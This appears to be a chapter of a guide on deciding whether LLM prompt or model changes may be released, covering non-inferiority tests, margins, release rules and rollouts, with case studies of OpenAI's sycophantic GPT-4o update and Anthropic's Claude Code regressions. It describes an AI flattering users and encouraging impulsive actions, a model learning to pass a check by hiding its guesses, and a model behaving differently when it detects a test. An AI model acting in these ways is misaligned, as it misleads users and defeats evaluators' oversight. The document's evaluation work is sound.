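Training can also change how a behaviour shows up in the measurements without reducing the behaviour. Suppose the help-desk team wants fewer guesses on unanswerable questions, and its training penalises replies with phrases like "I assume" or "this is probably". The phrases will disappear, and a check that looks for them will record fewer guesses. But the assistant may still be guessing, now in a confident tone that customers are more likely to believe. To find out, the team has to compare each claim in the reply with the help documents. It also has to use a check that wasn't used in training, because training on a check teaches the model to pass it in whatever way is easiest.

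## How to decide whether a change may be released

Releasing a candidate whenever no test finds a significant drop rewards poor testing, because the fewer items a team uses, the less likely a test is to detect a real drop.

### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

Only three results flipped on the fictional help desk's 60 refusal items. That is too few for the McNemar test to block the new prompt, even if all three had been negative flips.

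Medical trials have the same problem. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that cutting the number of participants makes a non-significant result much more likely without making the treatments any more alike. Researchers often overlook this. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim was based on a test that had merely failed to find a difference.

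Tests designed to detect a worse model, like those of Kübler and colleagues, rarely flag a version that is as good as the old one, but they don't limit how often a bad version passes.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated how often a harmful change is released. They compared a candidate with the old version on 32 categories of 512 items each. The candidate was better in 31 categories and 2.2 points worse in the last, which exceeded the 2-point loss the team would tolerate. A rule that released the candidate unless a test detected harm let it through in 99.7 percent of trials, compared with 92.7 percent when there was only one category. The rule did worse with more categories because it corrected for multiple comparisons, which makes harm harder to detect.

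That candidate was only 0.2 points over the limit, so releasing it would have done little damage. In a more worrying calculation of theirs, a candidate's true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10, which is roughly what a category of 20 items might give. The same kind of rule would release this candidate 56 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent for a non-inferiority test.

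### Testing for non-inferiority

A *non-inferiority test* assumes that the candidate is unacceptably worse until the results show otherwise. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, define it for two models that answer the same items. If d is the true change in the pass rate and Δ is the non-inferiority margin, the two hypotheses are

H₀: d ≤ −Δ (the candidate is unacceptably worse)

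H₁: d > −Δ (any loss is smaller than the margin).

The candidate passes if the measured change minus 1.645 standard errors is above −Δ. This lower limit is a one-sided 95 percent bound. It uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a loss matters. It is also the lower end of an ordinary 90 percent interval, so a team can read the result from that interval. With a margin of 3 points, the possible results look like this:

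| 90% interval for the change | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1 to +4 points | Non-inferior |
| −2.5 to −0.5 points | Worse, but by less than the margin, so still non-inferior |
| −6 to +3 points | Inconclusive |
| −15 to −4 points | Worse by more than the margin |

Tests of small effects are often inconclusive. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compared compressed versions of programming models on 542 tasks. For the smallest model, the loss from a popular four-bit format was not significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.14), but the format also failed a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin. A team whose release rule was "no significant drop" would have accepted the format.

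Because a candidate has to pass in every protected category, the team doesn't need to correct for the number of categories. If the true loss exceeds the margin in one category, the candidate can be released only if it passes the test there, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. In the simulation with 32 categories, this rule released the harmful candidate in 2.6 percent of trials.

Requiring a candidate to pass in every category can block harmless ones. If a harmless candidate has an 80 percent chance of passing in each of three categories, and the results are independent, it has only a 51 percent chance of passing all three.

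### A release rule in three parts

A team can write its whole release rule down before it runs the test:

1. The target category must improve, with the lower bound of the gain above zero or above some minimum that makes the change worthwhile.
2. Every protected category must pass a non-inferiority test with its own margin.
3. Certain named failures, such as disclosing another customer's data, block the release even if they happen once.

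The baseline stays in use if the candidate fails any part or if any part was not measured. When a change is meant to save money, the first part can require a lower cost instead of a higher pass rate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a method as more efficient only if its results are non-inferior and the interval for its use of some resource lies entirely below the old method's.

Requiring a clear gain keeps out many changes that do nothing useful. *TAME* (2026) tested this with an automatic prompt optimiser under deliberately difficult conditions: few items for each decision and a strong starting prompt. When the optimiser accepted any apparent improvement, it accepted 12 edits per run, and 45 percent of them brought no gain on the test items. In 7 of 10 runs, it put into use a prompt that scored more than 2 points below an earlier one. In two runs, the score in at least one category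 fell more than 20 points below its starting level.

When an edit had to improve the score by at least one standard error, no run had a fall of either size, although 9 of the 39 accepted edits still brought no gain. The optimiser accepted a third as many edits and ended with nearly the same total gain (3.4 points instead of 3.7). Requiring two standard errors was too strict, because the final gain was about 2 points lower and two of the ten runs accepted no edits.

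*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a written rule of this kind for a model that trains on tasks it sets itself. A new version must show a significant improvement in a paired test, and its accuracy must not fall by more than 5 points on the held-out suite of any earlier release. A check that nobody ran counts as failed. The 5-point limit seems to apply to the measured accuracy, without an interval, so a version whose true loss is exactly 5 points would pass about half the time. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a rule of this type released the harmful candidate in about 41 percent of trials.

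*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking assistants that answer from company documents. A consulting firm uses it with clients. The system blocks a version if even one output leaks personal data or a password, contains a forbidden phrase or is wrongly formatted. The people who configure a test can't switch these blocks off. Each run ends in one of four results: promote, manual review, block or "not evaluable". Missing evidence can lead to a review but never to a promotion.

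The system's statistical rule promotes a candidate if the estimated probability of a loss greater than 3 points is below 40 percent, which is more lenient than the limit of about 5 percent in a non-inferiority test. Because the limit is so high, the rule improves only slightly on comparing the two pass rates with an allowance of 3 points. In simulations with 200 items, where the candidate was 5 points worse in every category, the rule promoted 22 percent of candidates and the simple comparison promoted 29 percent. A 5 percent limit, however, would promote only about one in five candidates that were exactly as good as the baseline, because 200 items are too few and the method treats the two runs as unrelated. Comparing the runs item by item would help.

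### Choosing the margin first

A margin should reflect how much harm a loss would do. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking how large an advantage the old treatment could have before it outweighed the benefits of the new one. The help desk might ask how many more customers in a hundred could get an invented answer in exchange for more reliable JSON. If the answer is none, as it would be for leaked invoices, the failure belongs on the list of those that block a release outright.

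Drug trials often also limit the margin to half of the smallest plausible benefit of the standard drug over a placebo, so that a new drug can't pass after losing most of that benefit. A similar limit would work for prompts. If the current instruction on refusals raises the pass rate by at least 4 points over a prompt without it, the margin should be at most 2 points.

The team also has to set the margin before it sees any results, because afterwards it can always find a margin that the candidate meets. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recorded its margin of 2 points in advance and used it in every later comparison of accuracy. It recommends a smaller margin for users for whom a wrong action is much worse than a manual review.

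Patodiya says the 3-point margin in the study of compressed models was "chosen after seeing the data". The study's verdicts hold only for margins from 2.6 to 3.1 points. They also depend partly on the statistical test. After correction for testing four model sizes, the p-values for two of the sizes were 0.051 with one test and 0.041 with another. The finding that the four-bit format does little harm except in the smallest model may well be right, but someone who had fixed a margin of 2 points in advance might have reached a different verdict from the same data.

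Bad measurement makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Axelsson warns that two treatments look alike when doctors deliver both badly. An unreliable judge model likewise makes two prompts look alike, because its errors shrink any measured loss. A team that hopes to find no difference has little reason to notice these errors, so it should calibrate the judge before the test.

Accepted losses can also add up. If five releases in a row each pass despite losing 3 points, the fifth version is 15 points worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest also comparing every candidate with one fixed reference version, or limiting the total loss over all releases. The fixed reference is probably easier, since it needs only one extra set of saved answers.

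### The verdict on the new prompt

Suppose the help-desk team named JSON extraction as its target in advance and set a margin of 3 points for each of the other categories. The results would be:

| Category | Change | One-sided 95% lower bound | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | +16.0 points | +9.1 | above 0 | passes |
| Billing questions | +2.5 points | −2.1 | above −3 | passes |
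| Unanswerable questions | −11.3 points | −18.4 | above −3 | fails |
| Requests to refuse | +1.7 points | −3.1 | above −3 | not shown |

The new prompt may not be released because it scores lower on unanswerable questions. It gains 3.0 points over the whole suite, but under the rule, a gain in one category can't offset a loss in another.

The refusal results would also have blocked the change, although they improved. The lower bound misses the margin by only a tenth of a point, but three flips are too few for the normal approximation used to calculate it. The Bonett–Price method, which suits small counts better, gives a bound of −4.3 points. Sixty items would be too few even with no negative flips, because the true rate of negative flips could still be as high as 4.9 percent. Ruling out a rate of 3 percent would take 99 items with no negative flips.

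For a test with an 80 percent chance of clearing a candidate that is exactly as good as the baseline, the number of items needed is about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × flip rate / Δ².

At the 5 percent flip rate seen on refusals, a margin of 3 points requires about 344 refusal items, almost six times as many as the help desk has now. If it can't write that many, it could agree to a wider margin before the next test. A margin of 5 points would require only about 124. It could also have people read more of the refusals, but it shouldn't describe the category as cleared.

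Some categories are too small for any candidate to pass. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small networks that read handwritten digits, with about 36 test images per digit and a margin of 3 points. They used Hoeffding's bound, which makes very few assumptions about the data. In its general form, it subtracts about 41 points from the measured change with 36 items. The procedure kept the old network every time, even when further training had raised the average accuracy from 94.8 to 95.9 percent.

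A person also needs to read the new prompt's replies to the seven refusal items it failed. The old prompt failed six of these items too, but any reply that discloses another customer's data would still block the release under the third part of the rule. If the old prompt has the same fault, it needs to be fixed too.

Next, the team finds the line that causes the invented answers, changes it and tests again. The new release test needs new items, because a bad prompt will eventually pass by luck if the team keeps testing on the same ones. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidates were slightly beyond the tolerance. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5 percent test led to a harmful release in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the 5 percent among the 100 candidates cut this to 3.0 percent.

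### Updating a version chosen on the same items

New test items are expensive, but a team can safely reuse old ones to check whether further training improved a model it chose using those items. Suppose it tests three fine-tuned models on 256 items, keeps the one with the highest score and trains that model further. The chosen model's score is probably too high because of the winner's curse, so the usual advice is to test both the chosen model (the parent) and its update (the child) on new items.

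Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, show that reuse errs towards caution here. The measured gain is the child's score minus the parent's, so good luck in the parent's score makes the gain look smaller. If the parent's true pass rate is 80 percent but it scored 82, a child with a true rate of 81 percent will typically appear a point worse, unless it shares some of the parent's luck. When a team picks the best of 20 new drafts and compares it with the old prompt, the luck is in the candidate's score, so the gain looks too large.

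Reusing old items also requires fewer new answers, because the parent's answers already exist. A team that can collect 256 new answers can compare the two versions on 256 old items but on only 128 fresh ones, which need an answer from each version.

Chen and Li prove that a one-sided McNemar test for improvement approves a child that is no better than its parent at most 5 percent of the time. This is a stronger result than a bias towards caution on average, which doesn't guarantee few false approvals. The test counts the items that only one of the two versions passes and assumes that, if the versions are equally good, these items split evenly between them. But a parent that fails an item scores lower and is a little less likely to be chosen. Among chosen parents, these items are therefore less likely to favour the child, which makes a false approval less likely. The proof holds even if the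 competing models tend to fail the same items.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The items are independent draws from the same source, with no groups of related questions.
- The selection and the later test use the same pass-or-fail rule.
- The team chose the parent only because it had the highest score, and had fixed a rule for ties.
- The method of making the update was settled without using the results on those items.
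- The guarantee covers one update, not a series of them.

The condition about the update often rules out prompt editing, because engineers usually write their edits in response to items the model failed. The method suits a planned round of training better. It tests for an average improvement, so it can't replace the non-inferiority tests for each category.

Chen and Li tried their method, which uses the old items and adds fresh ones if the budget allows, on 224 sets of models ("cohorts"). In 112 earlier cohorts, the task was to produce the right grammatical form of a word, and every update was beneficial. Their method approved 99 of these updates, while a test of equal cost on fresh items alone approved 86, so average accuracy was 1.03 points higher with their method. The comparison was retrospective, and because no update was harmful, it could only show how often each method approved good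 ones.

The other 112 cohorts came from experiments planned in advance, in which half of the updates used sound training and half used training meant to cause forgetting or overfitting.

| Task | Method | Sound training approved | Bad training approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms (64 cohorts) | Reused items | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Word forms (64 cohorts) | Fresh items only | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
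| Bank customers' requests (48 cohorts) | Reused items | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Bank customers' requests (48 cohorts) | Fresh items only | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The only badly trained update that the method approved was 1.9 points better than its parent. Both methods therefore protected well against harmful updates, but reuse showed no advantage in accuracy. It was 0.22 points behind on word forms and 0.23 points ahead on the bank requests, and both intervals include zero. The sound updates gained 10 to 12 points on average, which even a small test can detect. Reuse probably helps most when an update gains about 4 to 8 points.

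The old answers also make it possible to stop testing early. The child can't improve on an item the parent passed, so it is often clear before the end that the remaining items won't change the decision. On the bank requests, stopping early would have saved an average of 96 of the 256 model calls, compared with 48 for fresh items. Chen and Li calculated these savings from complete runs and did not measure time or money.

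### From the first edit to full release

Running every test on every change would be slow, so a team can start with the quick tests and run the slower ones only on changes that pass.

The help desk might run a quick subset of ten items from each category whenever someone changes a line of the prompt. Ten unanswerable questions drawn at random would have included at least one of the new prompt's eleven negative flips about 79 percent of the time. One flip doesn't prove that the change did harm, but the engineer can read the answer and look for a problem. If each item takes an hour, the help desk can choose the subset with a system that ranks categories by risk, such as CASPER.

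The team runs the full suite on each release candidate and applies the three-part rule at this stage. If a release combines several changes, the team has to test them together, even if each passed alone.

For spot checks, testers read the flipped answers and use the assistant freely, including in ways the test suite doesn't cover. Their objections need a defined effect, such as delaying the release until someone has written test items for the problem. Otherwise, people can easily use a good score to overrule a vague complaint.

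*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests starting with a shadow deployment, in which the new version answers real requests but nobody acts on its answers. A limited release to a few users can follow, with stopping criteria set in advance. The trial has to be large enough to reveal the failures that matter. If a fault affects one conversation in a thousand, there is a 74 percent chance that it won't appear in 300 conversations, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Customers may be pleased with an invented answer until they act on it, so the help desk should check a sample of replies against its documents rather than rely on ratings. Real use is also worth monitoring because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

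In a **gradual rollout**, the team raises the new version's share of traffic in steps and waits at each one long enough for problems that develop slowly to appear. Anthropic calls such a wait a "soak period". If some users stay on the old version, the team can compare the two groups over the same days, when both versions receive the same mix of requests.

The old prompt, model and settings must remain ready to use after a release, and someone should have practised rolling back to them. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, each release has a permanent record of its data, settings and test results, and a single command returns the service to the version from which the current one was trained. A company that rents its model has less control, because the provider may withdraw the old version.

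### When the provider changes the model

An assistant's behavior can change even when the team running it has changed nothing, because the provider can update the model without renaming it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch, all under the same name. If a provider offers dated versions, a team should use one instead of a name that always points to the latest model. It can then test each new version before switching.

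The software around a model can change even when the model version stays the same. In the spring of 2026, some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained of worse answers. The models had not changed, but Anthropic had altered a default setting, the handling of earlier reasoning and the system prompt. Customers who called the models directly were unaffected.

Scheduled reruns can catch unannounced changes. The help desk might run the suite every week on the live system and compare the results with the run that approved the current version. Comparing each week only with the one before could miss a slow decline. If each weekly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the tests are roughly independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any change is 93 percent. The help desk should therefore repeat the run after an alarm before alerting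 anyone.

Zeloni and colleagues note that hosted judge models also change without notice, and their system requires a new check against human labels whenever the judge's version changes. To detect unannounced changes, the help desk can have the judge rescore the same saved answers every week. Since the answers stay the same, a change in their scores means the judge has changed.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* treats such reruns as an ongoing requirement for software used in fields like clinical research. It proposes a frozen test suite that covers core tasks, past failures, privacy, bias and forbidden advice. The suite runs automatically after every change that calls for a before-and-after check, including a change of provider. The records help the company show an auditor how it approved each version. The framework also calls for written thresholds for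 blocking a release, and a clear division of work between the people who build a feature and those who review its tests.

This proposal is sensible and is illustrated with one assistant for a clinical research platform, but it includes no measurements of how many problems it catches. A frozen suite also becomes outdated as attackers and users find new weaknesses, so the framework turns each successful attack into a new test. These tests are added between editions, and each edition stays fixed so that results can be compared.

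### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a risk to mental health.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using customer feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

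The update then went through OpenAI's normal review. Results on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and its researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the unease of a few testers and released the update.

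The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because its measurements included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both the reward and the ratings, so the trial could not show whether pleasing users was good for them.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and watched the early results over the weekend. By Sunday, it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

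Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on human judgement, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some versions earlier, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

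### Anthropic's changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's trouble came from three separate changes. On March 4, 2026, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the change.

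On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to save work when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step, so the assistant became forgetful and repeated itself. Several reviews by people and programs, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

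The third change was a line in the system prompt. A new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with the model on April 16. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

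Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that test contained or how much its score normally varies, so the evidence for the drop is hard to judge. A low score on one of many tests could be due to chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. Withdrawing the line was reasonable even on weak evidence, because longer replies do much less harm than worse code.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

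Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model whenever the Claude Code system prompt changes, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the assistant less capable will get a soak period and a gradual rollout. More of its staff will use the same build as customers. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had that context.

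### Where the checks failed

| Change | Results before release | What went wrong | Time until reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Good tests and user trial, uneasy testers | No test measured sycophancy | 4 days until rollback began |
| Lower reasoning effort | Slightly worse answers, much faster | Users minded the loss more than Anthropic expected | 34 days |
| Deleting old reasoning | Passed reviews and automated tests | The bug appeared only after an idle hour | 15 days |
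| Length limit | No regressions in the usual suite | A broader suite showed a 3 percent drop | 4 days |

A strict release rule would probably have stopped only the length limit, and only if it had required the broader suite. That suite could detect the loss, but Anthropic ran it only after the release. A non-inferiority margin can't protect a category that has no test items, so it would not have caught the sycophancy. Catching the reasoning bug required a test that left a session idle for an hour. Anthropic knew about the loss from the lower effort setting and accepted it, so a margin would have helped there only if it reflected how much users were willing to give up.

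Both companies also released combinations of changes that did more harm than they had expected from the individual changes. OpenAI had tested its training changes separately before merging them, and Anthropic says the length limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes.

Anthropic needed wider tests and slower releases to get the information it lacked, whereas OpenAI already had a warning from its testers, so it gave human judgement more power to stop a launch. OpenAI's promise may be harder to keep, because testers may again object to a version that users say they prefer.
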